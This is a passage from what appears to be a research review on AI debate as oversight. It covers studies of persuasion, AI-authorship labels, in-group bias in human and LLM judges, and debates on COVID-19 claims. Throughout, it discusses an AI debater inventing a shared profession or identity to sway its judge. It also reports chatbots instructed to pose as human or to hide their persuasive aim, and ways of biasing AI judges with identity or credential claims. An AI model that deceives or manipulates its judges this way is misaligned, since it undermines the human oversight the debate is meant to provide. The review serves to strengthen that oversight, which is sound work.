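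| Outcome | Chatbot argued for the proposition | Chatbot argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Perceived competence | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| Perceived persuasiveness | 0.27 | −0.25 |
| Actual movement towards its position | −0.19 | 0.10 |

People trusted a chatbot more, and thought it more competent and persuasive, when it shared their opinion. But the chatbot that disagreed with them changed their opinions more.

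Part of the reversal may be a statistical artefact. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. This drift looks like persuasion when the chatbot disagrees with them and like resistance when it agrees. The experiment had no control group that rated its opinions twice without a conversation, so the size of the drift is unknown. People who already agree with the chatbot also have less room to move towards its position, although only about 3% of participants were at the very end of the scale. It is therefore safer to conclude that agreement raised trust without a matching gain in persuasion than that disagreement persuades better.

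Sharing an opinion is also different from sharing an identity, and Eder's chatbot did not claim to belong to any group. Nor can a debater choose to agree with the judge if the organiser has assigned its answer. Still, the gap between trust and persuasion resembles the one Chu and colleagues found for Francis Collins. It is a reason to ask a judge for the probability of each answer rather than a rating of the debaters.

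Trust could still affect those probabilities if the judge starts without a view. Eder's participants discussed questions of value on which most people already had a view, and they could rely on that view when a chatbot they trusted argued with them.

Oh's method would be a reasonable way to find out. An experimenter could tell nurses that they were talking to an AI, have it argue for one answer to a factual question with or without an invented nursing career, and record the probability the nurses gave that answer before and after the argument. The groups would need to be much larger than Oh's, which had fewer than 60 people each. With groups of that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. Having the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require nearly 400 people in each group.

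## Telling people that a message was written by AI

The simplest defence against a debater that claims to be a nurse is AI disclosure, or telling the judge that the debater is an AI system. Researchers have tested disclosure many times, but almost always on messages whose author claimed nothing in common with the reader. Their experiments therefore show fairly well whether disclosure weakens an argument, but not whether it weakens an appeal to shared identity.

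### The same message under three labels

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They chose four issues on which few people have firm views, so that the messages had a chance of persuading people. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

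Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message, and average support rose by 9.74 points. Of those who saw a label, 92.0% believed it. The table shows how much the AI label changed the message's persuasive effect.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label and human-expert label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
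| AI label and no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label and human-expert label, without those who disbelieved the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The labels also did not reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The intervals rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Compared with the human label, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by up to 2.89 points, about 30% of the average shift. The estimate in the bottom row comes closest to significance but is the least trustworthy. It excludes 57 people who doubted the human label and only 29 who doubted the AI label. People who doubt what they are told about an author may be harder to persuade in general, and removing more of them from the human-label group would make that group look more persuadable.

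The comparison with no label is also imperfect, because 31% of participants who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message, 39% thought that a person had, and the rest were unsure. The gap between the two labels is a closer measure of what a debater gains by passing as human.

Gallegos and colleagues checked whether the result depended on party, education, age, knowledge of the policy or experience with AI. They found a difference only for age. Older people responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.13 points (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 5.80). This difference was only just statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons.

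Both labels included the word "expert", which may partly explain the result. Readers may trust a message more when they are told that an expert AI wrote it than when they are told only that an AI did.

### Chatbots that posed as human

A conversation gives people more opportunity to react to the speaker. In December 2024, for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited 5,198 people online and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet talk to about half of them. Claude argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge state residents. It introduced itself to some participants as Claude, an AI assistant. With others it posed as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso, Texas, and had instructions not to admit to being an AI. The rest watched a video, either of a real teacher making the case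 or on an unrelated subject.

The researchers measured support for immigrants' access to college funding on a five-point scale. Compared with the unrelated video, the two versions of the chatbot together raised support by 0.363 points immediately after the conversation and by 0.206 points five weeks later. Posing as Nicole added 0.00 points at first (standard error 0.033) and 0.018 points after five weeks (standard error 0.038). Given these standard errors, the pose probably added no more than about 0.065 points at first, less than a fifth of the chatbot's effect.

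Nicole's introduction claimed a relevant identity, since teachers see what happens to students who cannot afford college. But the researchers did not match that identity to the participants, few of whom are likely to have been teachers in El Paso. The experiment therefore tests whether claiming relevant experience helps, and provides little evidence about whether sharing the listener's group helps.

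The result also calls for caution because the article reports no check on whether participants believed Nicole was human. Both greetings in the published instructions begin with "AI Assistant", and if participants saw that, few would have been fooled. Another reason for caution is that the conversations differed in length as well as name. Nicole typically wrote 233 words and Claude 286, so Nicole may have been slightly more persuasive per word.

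*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, also describes a second experiment by the same team, on immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. That experiment compared one kind of chatbot with campaign advertisements and did not vary what the chatbot called itself, so only the first experiment, on immigration, bears on disclosure.

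The second experiment in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared a chatbot, paid human persuaders and a written list of arguments. Each reduced polarization over immigration by roughly 10 percentage points. This shows that AI and people can be about equally persuasive, but the experiment didn't test whether knowing which one is speaking makes a difference, because the wording changed along with the speaker and nobody read the chatbot's words under a human name.

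### A contrary result on COVID-19

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot was about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories whether or not they thought it was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. Some participants knew they were debating an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions in every case.

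People who knew it was an AI became 7.06 points less confident in the theory on average, while a control group barely changed. Confidence fell by 5.88 points more among those who thought it was human (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17), so their total drop was nearly twice as large. The team had expected people to resist an AI less than a human because they would not fear losing face in front of it.

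The comparison is not fully randomized, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. That was about a third of the human-label group, judging by the reported sample sizes. The people who remained were more trusting, which probably exaggerates the gap between the labels. The exclusions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the two labels would have had equal effects only if the 87 had finished the conversation about 5 points more confident in the theory than they began.

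When participants knew the chatbot was an AI, they rated it as less neutral and as more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. In the team's analysis, the difference in perceived neutrality explained much of the gap in persuasion. This is suggestive at best, because people gave these ratings after the conversation, and those it had persuaded may have been more inclined to call the chatbot neutral.

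Ballot and colleagues suggest that labels matter more when the subject is health, where people feel they have more at stake, and that people may have grown warier of language models since the earlier experiment. Other evidence supports the first explanation. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for some of the loss. A nurse judging the debate about wound dressings may therefore care more about the label than Gallegos's readers did when reading about student athletes.

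### Labels that change how credible a message seems

Much of the evidence that AI labels hurt a message comes from experiments that asked people to rate the message. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) asked for both ratings and opinions. In mid-2024, they showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

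| Outcome | Effect of the AI label | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy (five-point scale) | −0.163 | < 0.001 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy (four-point scale) | −0.096 | < 0.01 |
| Support for the policy (five-point scale) | −0.022 | 0.62 |
| Concern about misinformation online (five-point scale) | −0.014 | 0.74 |

The label made the article seem slightly less accurate without changing what readers thought of the policy. The same people judged both after reading the same article, so this is the best evidence that studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. But nobody rated the policy without reading an article, so the article may not have changed anyone's opinion, in which case there was no persuasion for the label to reduce.

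Differences in the outcome measured cannot fully explain the mixed results either. Gallegos and colleagues also asked about accuracy and found that the label had no effect, while Ballot and colleagues found an effect on belief. The wording of the label may matter, since "an expert AI model" is more reassuring than "ChatGPT". Familiarity may matter too, since the label reduced perceived accuracy less when Wang and colleagues first told readers a little about generative AI.

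Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers distrusted labelled headlines, even true or human-written ones, because they took the label to mean that AI had written them entirely.

Labels have a clearer effect on images. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling a picture as AI-generated reduced belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded something, whereas an argument that a single exam cannot represent a student's abilities is equally good whoever wrote it. The preprint *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labels on images reduced belief in posts even when the accompanying claims were true, so readers doubted the text as well as the picture.

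When an AI debater says "I have seen what daily changes do to new skin," the claim is more like the photograph than the argument about exams, because it has value only if someone was there to see. Telling the judge that an AI wrote the message should therefore weaken this kind of testimony more than it weakens reasoning about infection, which she can follow for herself.

### When a label helps the false side

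In a debate between two AI systems, both sides carry the label. If the label makes every statement a little less credible, both sides lose roughly the same credibility and the verdict stays the same. Disclosure changes the result only if it affects one side more than the other.

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, a paper in the Journal of Science Communication, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, four of them accurate and four based on rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red notice at the top warning that the content had been detected as AI-generated. With the notice, participants rated the accurate posts about 0.21 points less credible on a five-point scale and the false posts more credible.

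If this happened in a debate, disclosure would help the dishonest debater and hurt the honest one. Lin and Zhang think that people see machines as objective, which helps a falsehood that sounds factual, but also as cold, which detracts from a good explanation. The effect could also have a simpler cause. The researchers kept accurate posts that a test group had found credible and false posts that it had not. If the label simply made readers less sure of their own judgement, it would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle and produce the same result.

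Eight posts are too few to support a general rule, and Lin and Zhang measured credibility one post at a time. Unlike the Weibo readers in this experiment, a debate judge hears an opponent explain what is wrong with the false claim. The finding is still a reason to measure how often judges reach the right answer with and without disclosure, because accuracy could fall even if average persuasion stayed the same.

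### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Most of these experiments date from before people had much experience of chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran theirs in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began to require providers to tell users when they are talking to an AI. A chatbot built on a GPT-5.6 model argued for a policy with 1,500 UK adults. The policies covered 60 issues on which earlier work had shown that people were open to persuasion. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a position, use facts and evidence, and hide that it was trying to persuade.

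| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made practically no difference. The adjusted estimate was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This is probably because people learned nothing new from the label. Afterwards, 98–99% of each group, including the group that saw no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of the group without a label also remembered seeing one.

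So this result cannot show what happens when disclosure corrects a mistaken belief that the speaker is human. Other evidence on this is weak. In exploratory analyses from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who had talked to a human adviser could not tell whether the adviser was human, and 53% thought it was an AI. Those who guessed wrong were persuaded about as often as those who guessed correctly, but the researchers had not assigned these beliefs at random.

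Showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect. People who saw them argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim together, so they cannot tell which of the three mattered.

A debate judge already knows from the rules that each side aims to win, so she may begin about as guarded as the third group and learn little from a reminder. But the rules don't cover how a debater might try to win. An organiser could warn her that debaters sometimes invent a profession to match the judge's, which would be closer to disclosing the method. Nobody seems to have tested such a warning.

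### Which identity appeals survive disclosure

The experiments of Gallegos, Chen and Rauchfleisch found that labels leave persuasion as strong as before, but the messages they tested made no appeal to a shared group. The results therefore don't show whether disclosure would weaken identity appeals. Suppose that a debater's arguments move a judge by 10 points, and that "as a fellow nurse" adds 4 more when she believes it. After disclosure, the arguments may still move her by 10 points, as the labelling experiments suggest. The claim to be a nurse, which those experiments did not test, could still add 4, add nothing, or make the debater less persuasive if the judge resents the lie.

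Separating the effect of claiming to be a nurse from the effect of the AI label would take four groups of nurses. All would read the same argument, but the author would either claim to be a nurse or not, and would be described as either an AI or a person. No published experiment appears to have done this. If the claim has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with a human author and none with an AI author, the researchers would need nearly 800 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

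The closest experiment concerns an AI that seems to favour one group. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a language model was less persuasive when people had reason to think it politically biased. Those who received the stronger of two treatments also rated it as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. People can evidently see a machine as taking a side, so group loyalties may still affect a judge who knows that a debater is an AI. However, this is evidence about distrust, and a debater that seems hostile could lose support even if one that seems friendly gained none.

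The form of the appeal probably matters more than the label. Disclosure contradicts "as a fellow nurse, I", because a judge who accepts that the speaker is an AI can't also accept that it has worked on a ward. The claim then gives her no reason to believe the conclusion. It may still influence her, since the people in Oh and colleagues' experiment warmed to a chatbot whose past was obviously invented. In a debate, though, the opponent can point to the disclosure, and the judge may then treat the false claim as a sign of how the debater behaves in general. The participants who learned that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had been told to conceal its aim reacted in much this way.

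Claiming to be a nurse also implies expertise, and disclosing that the debater is an AI does little to weaken that impression. Gallegos's readers found an "expert AI model" about as persuasive as a human policy expert. A debater that can no longer pose as a colleague could say that its training covered a great deal of nursing research. This might impress the judge just as much, but it would appeal to knowledge rather than a shared identity, so it would work as well on a doctor or an accountant.

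Disclosing that an AI wrote a message does not contradict an in-group endorsement quoted in it. If a real nurse recommended leaving dressings in place, her recommendation is the same when an AI quotes it. A 2025 preprint by Gallegos and colleagues offers limited evidence that endorsements still persuade people after disclosure. They had GPT-4o write persuasive messages using evidence and expert endorsements, and the messages worked equally well with an AI label. They did not test the endorsements separately, and the experts did not belong to the readers' own groups. Disclosure mainly adds doubt about whether the quotation is genuine, because people know that language models sometimes make things up.

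The effect of an AI label on identity signals is harder to predict. These signals contain no statement that the label could contradict, but a judge may find a complaint about long shifts absurd if they know a language model wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues expected labels to weaken AI messages that sound human more than the dry, factual ones they tested. Identity signals may also provide little advantage for disclosure to remove, since GPT-4 gained nothing overall by writing like a member of the reader's party, even when it hid that it was an AI.

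If style does influence the judge, its effect could outlast the label's, because she reads the label once, or sees it in a banner that she soon stops noticing, but encounters the style in every sentence. To remove the style, an organiser would need to have both debaters' speeches rewritten in the same plain language before she read them, and the rewriting might lose details that a nurse would have found useful.

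## Language models as judges of in-group and out-group speakers

Training a debater can take thousands of verdicts, and paying nurses to give them all would be slow and expensive. The judge may therefore be another language model. This model has no profession or nationality, but it learned from text in which people trust their own group and doubt outsiders, and it could have picked up the same habit. Disclosing that a debater is an AI may also affect the two kinds of judge differently, because it places the debater outside a nurse's group but may place it inside a language model's.

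### Seven peers who agree on a wrong answer

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether group labels affect how readily a model gives up a correct answer. They adapted the experiment by Abrams and colleagues for 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it got the question right, the researchers asked it again in a fresh conversation that first listed the answers of seven "participants" who all chose the same wrong option. The researchers wrote these answers themselves, each a single letter with no reasons. Conformity is the share of trials on which the model switched to the participants' wrong answer. Of the nine sets of questions, one asked the model to match lines made of equals signs, four tested knowledge of science and related subjects, and four required several steps of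 reasoning.

The researchers used a sentence in the instructions to tell the model which group it belonged to, and they labelled each answer with the participant's group. They used three kinds of group. In the first, they assigned the model to Group Blue and the participants to Group Blue or Group Green, without giving the colours any meaning. In the second, they told the model that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were "AI assistants like you" while others were human. In the third, the participants came either from the model's own family, such as Llama, or from the GPT family.

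| Group label | In-group peers, answer only | Out-group peers, answer only | In-group peers, reasoning first | Out-group peers, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Average of the three | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

Without labels, the models conformed on 13.3% of trials when they gave only an answer. An in-group majority raised this to 16.7% on average, and an out-group majority lowered it to 7.6%.

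These effects are small. The in-group increase is about one extra mistake in 29 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 6.3 percentage points, not adjusted for the number of comparisons. The out-group decrease is somewhat larger, with an interval of 2.2 to 9.1 points. In a debate, an opponent with an out-group label might therefore lose more than a debater with an in-group label gains. The total gap of 9 points is far smaller than the gap Abrams and colleagues found when people answered aloud, but close to the 7 points they found when people answered in private.

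The gap was widest for the colour groups, although a participant's colour group is no guide to whether they are right. The 4.2% conformity rate looks like good judgement only because the participants were always wrong. Soffer and colleagues point out that the models were not checking the facts. The study did not test correct majorities, so it does not show how often a model would reject a right answer from the other group.

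The design may also understate how much peers influence a debate judge, because the models had already shown they could answer every question without help. Each model tended to conform most on the question sets that were hardest for the other models.

### Reasoning before answering

Soffer and colleagues then told the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Conformity without labels fell by half, from 13.3% to 6.7%. It was 8.1% with an in-group majority and 5.6% with an out-group majority, and neither rate differed reliably from 6.7%. The researchers conclude that reasoning neutralises both the in-group and out-group effects.

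That is slightly too strong, because a direct comparison of the two majorities still shows a gap of 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.7). Reasoning removed about three-quarters of the original gap. The rest came mainly from the colour and family labels, since the gap between AI and human peers was under one point and could be due to chance.

A developer who wants good verdicts would probably let the judge reason, so the smaller figures are the better guide to a carefully run debate. A developer who needs many verdicts might turn reasoning off to save money and bring back the larger effects. Reading the judge's reasoning may not reveal the problem. Soffer's team cites earlier work in which models' written explanations left out the cues that had changed their answers.

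### Disclosing an AI speaker to an AI judge

Models conformed more to peers labelled as AI (17.4%) than to unlabelled peers (13.3%). The rate for peers labelled as human was 11.8%, not reliably different from the unlabelled rate. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to take human input seriously may keep them from giving human opinions less weight, as usually happens with an out-group. They also suggest that the models may have assumed the unlabelled peers were human, so the human label added no information.

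A debater that discloses it is an AI could therefore have an advantage before an AI judge that it would not have before a nurse, and its opponent could not expose the phrase "as a fellow language model" as a lie. Two AI debaters would share that label, so the advantage would matter most if an AI were arguing against a person, or if one debater quoted a nurse and the other quoted an AI.

Another of the team's tests resembles a person objecting to something several AI systems agree on. One of the seven participants gave the right answer and the other six gave the same wrong one. Conformity was 20.0% when the six were AI assistants and the one was human, compared with 17.4% when all seven were AI assistants and all were wrong. The correct human seems to have made the models slightly more likely to follow the AI majority, but the increase was only just statistically significant. When the models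 used reasoning, the human instead reduced conformity slightly, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

A judge model could see one AI debater as in-group and the other as out-group if the two came from different developers and one shared the judge's model family. The gap between own-family and GPT peers was 9.5 points without reasoning and 3.3 points with it. An organiser can largely prevent this by not telling the judge which models are debating, though a debater might still announce its family. The researchers supplied the labels in the experiment, and a model may be less ready to believe such a claim from a debater that is trying to win.

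Claiming a credential may persuade a judge more than claiming to belong to its group. In a further test, labels described the participants as having or lacking a safety credential, such as an audit. When the instructions said nothing about the model's own status, its conformity to a wrong majority was 19.6% if the majority had the credential and 6.2% if it did not. Conformity rose to 23.5% when both the majority and the model had the credential. Each credential was a single unverified sentence, which a debater could write about itself, but an organiser can check whether an audit took place and remove a false claim.

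### Persona judges and peers who resemble them

Researchers often tell a language model to judge as a particular person would. This persona gives the judge more traits for a speaker to share than a label like "Group Blue" or "AI assistant" does. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B to test whether persona judges favour speakers like themselves.

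The researchers took descriptions of invented Americans from a public collection and had a language model write six variations on each, ranging in similarity to the original from 0 ("completely unrelated") to 1 ("almost same"). Variations at 0.6 or above counted as in-group peers, and those at 0.4 or below as out-group peers. In their example, the judge is a 35-year-old software engineer, the in-group peer is a 34-year-old data scientist, and the out-group peer is a 28-year-old artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis.

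The judge answered a question alone, then read the two peers' conflicting answers and chose again. In the main test both peers were wrong, so neither deserved to be followed. Lei and colleagues measured two "truth deviation rates", which are the shares of trials on which the judge adopted the in-group peer's wrong answer and the out-group peer's wrong answer. They call the difference the tribe coefficient:

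tribe coefficient = in-group truth deviation rate − out-group truth deviation rate

On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, for example, GPT-4o chose the right answer 62.6% of the time when one peer was almost the same as the judge and the other was completely unrelated. The coefficient was 15.3 points. Each question had three options, so if GPT-4o always picked one of them, the two deviation rates add up to 37.4%, with about 26.4% for the similar peer and 11.1% for the unrelated one.

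When the peers' similarity scores were only 0.2 apart, the same calculation gives 18.2% and 11.7%. The in-group peer's influence grew with similarity, while the out-group peer's influence hardly changed. Soffer's team found instead that most of the gap came from models discounting the out-group.

Lei's team says it counted only questions the judge had first answered correctly alone, but the published figures do not seem to follow this rule. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the percentages for all three models fit counts out of the same 198 questions, and it is very unlikely that every model answered all of them correctly alone. The coefficient therefore partly measures whose answer a model adopts when it has none of its own. This makes it a worse measure of how often models abandon correct answers, but more relevant to debate, where the judge may not know the answer. Some of the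 largest figures also come from very few questions. GPT-4o's coefficient of 43.5 points on GPQA, for instance, appears to come from just 23.

### Identical answers and hidden identities

Lei and colleagues showed the judge a wrong answer from a single peer and changed only the description of that peer, so differences between wrong answers could not explain any difference in influence. Across three models and six sets of questions, the in-group peer always had more influence, by 2.0 to 11.6 points, with an average of 5.0. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38.3% of the time when it came from the in-group peer and 30.8% when it came from the out-group peer.

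Hearing an answer affected the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, much more than who gave it. On MMLU-Pro, the model adopted 75.5% of the in-group peer's wrong answers and 72.6% of the out-group peer's. A peer answering alone is more like a consultant than a debater. When two peers disagreed on the same benchmark, the gap between in-group and out-group reached 35.5 points for the most dissimilar pair, perhaps because a model that adopts almost any peer's answer has to choose between them somehow.

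The team also hid both peers' descriptions and labeled the peers "Anonymous Agent 1" and "Anonymous Agent 2". The tribe coefficient then fell close to zero, as expected if the descriptions had caused the effect.

In the test most like a debate, one peer had the right answer and the other had a wrong one. The table shows how often each model answered MMLU-Pro questions correctly.

| Model | Similarity gap 0.2, in-group peer right | Similarity gap 0.2, out-group peer right | Similarity gap 1.0, in-group peer right | Similarity gap 1.0, out-group peer right |
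|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 71.9% | 87.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9% | 71.9% | 86.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 65.2% | 86.1% | 49.8% |

At the larger similarity gap, GPT-4o was 29 percentage points more accurate when the peer who resembled it was right than when the other peer was right. Its average accuracy over the two cases was about 72% at both gaps. Favouring the similar peer helped when that peer was right and did about as much harm when it was wrong, as expected of an error that doesn't depend on the truth. In a debate, the same error would lower overall accuracy if the debater on the wrong side were more likely to pose as someone like the judge.

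Some of this favouritism could be a reasonable guess about expertise, since a data scientist probably knows more than an intuitive artist about many exam questions. Averaging over many personas should cancel part of this effect, because the judge is sometimes the artist. However, the team checked only that the personas were as similar as intended, not how knowledgeable they seemed.

The favouritism was also stronger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate. Across 57 subjects in the exam collection MMLU, the model's accuracy when answering alone had a correlation of −0.70 with its tribe coefficient. Soffer's team found a similar pattern for conformity. Together, these results suggest that identity matters most on hard questions, which are the kind that debate is meant for.

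### Telling the judge to ignore identity

Lei and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the favouritism, testing each with GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

- Identity-blind instruction tells the judge that it may play its persona but must judge facts objectively, without letting a shared background affect how it rates a peer's accuracy.
- Structured counterfactual reasoning has the judge list reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, and only then decide.
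- The heterogeneous perspective ensemble has the judge imagine what a neutral logician and a sceptic would say about the two answers before it decides.

All three methods lowered the tribe coefficient. The identity-blind instruction worked best, followed by counterfactual reasoning and then the imagined advisers. It also adds only one paragraph to the prompt, while the others need three rounds of questions.

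An organiser could easily give an AI judge this instruction. It should do little harm in a debate between AI systems, but it could lead the judge to discard useful evidence if the speakers were real people.

The result comes from one model and one set of questions, and the prompt stated the identity openly. Indirect signals of identity, such as ward slang, may be harder for a judge to disregard. It is also worth checking whether the instruction makes verdicts more accurate, because a judge can stop favouring similar speakers and still choose the wrong answer just as often.

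### Models that mark down authors from China

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that a model from a Chinese developer agreed less with statements when they were attributed to Chinese authors, which would be unexpected if models simply favoured their own side. They had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, first with no author named and then with various authors named, including "a person from China" and the models themselves.

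When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Naming a Chinese author lowered agreement for all four models. The largest drop, 6.2 points, was for DeepSeek Reasoner, the only Chinese model. On international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner and by 14.2 points for Grok 2, an American model.

In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its output gave the reason that someone from China should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model apparently lowered its rating because the statement departed from the position it expected of the author's group. Petty and colleagues suggested that people who argue against their own group can seem disloyal to human readers too.

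This reduces confidence that an AI judge will favour whoever shares its label. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements presented as their own, whereas the models that Soffer's team tested seemed to follow their own family. However, the first task was to agree or disagree with political statements, and the second was to choose the correct answers to exam questions. A debater who knows only that the judge is, say, a DeepSeek model could not safely predict which identity would help. Claiming to be Chinese might backfire, depending on the topic and the side the debater had to defend.

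### From bare answers to arguments

In most of these experiments the peers gave no reasons, so the judge could weigh only who had said what. Those experiments therefore could not test content-focused processing, including whether an AI judge reads an in-group speaker's case more closely. In one test, however, Lei and colleagues had each peer add a fact that made a conclusion more or less likely. GPT-4o moved more towards the conclusion when the supporting fact came from the in-group peer than from the out-group peer. These questions had no certain answer, so the test does not show whether GPT-4o became less accurate.

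Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, designed a simulation with fuller arguments. One model plays a "convincer" and another a "skeptic", each with an invented persona, and the two personas are 0%, 50% or 90% similar. The skeptic states its beliefs before and after reading the convincer's argument, and Roy measures the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. This measure does not show the direction of the change, so a skeptic that becomes more opposed to the argument can score as highly as one that accepts it. Roy also uses the skeptics as stand-ins for people, which assumes that models respond to similarity as people do.

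Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, provide the best evidence on identity claims that accompany arguments. They tried to persuade six models of wrong answers over up to four rounds. The messages repeated the claim or supported it with made-up evidence, appeals to authority or appeals to emotion. In one version, a note presented the source as "one of us". The questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. The table gives each model's resistance, averaged over the three subjects. Resistance is the percentage of questions on which the persuasion did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

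| Model | Without the note | With the "one of us" note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 49.3% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 32.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The note made three models between 3.5 and 5.0 points easier to persuade, about the size of the in-group effect that Soffer's team found. It made Mistral 7B much harder to persuade and had little effect on the other two. The same claim could therefore help a debater before one AI judge and hurt it before another. A nurse would at least recognise the group the note referred to, but with a language model it is unclear which group "one of us" refers to. No opponent contradicted the false messages either, so these models were more like judges in a consultancy than in a debate.

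All of these experiments used models that are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may resist better. Among the models Soffer's team tested, those with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less than the smallest ones. But when Huang and colleagues argued with Qwen models, the 72-billion-parameter model gave in more often than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Their results also show that, in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, the models became easier to persuade on average when they had to state their confidence with each answer. An organiser who asks an AI judge for a probability instead of a simple verdict would need to check that doing so does not make the judge easier to persuade.

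## AI debates before judges whose beliefs were known

In most of the experiments on AI judges, the judge saw other speakers' answers without reasons. Three studies instead used complete debates between AI systems, with judges whose beliefs the researchers had measured or assigned. They provide evidence on whether a debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong, and on whether debaters adapt to what they know about the judge.

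### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each session covered one claim that experts had checked against journal articles. One such claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judge said whether the claim was true before and after taking part in a debate or a consultancy. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In the consultancies, one copy argued for a single side, which was right about half the time. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

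| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by only 6.9 points, and much of the gap came from consultancy, which lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points. Sceptical judges gained about as much from debate (7.0 points), but they also gained from consultancy, so the difference between the two methods was smaller for them and could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

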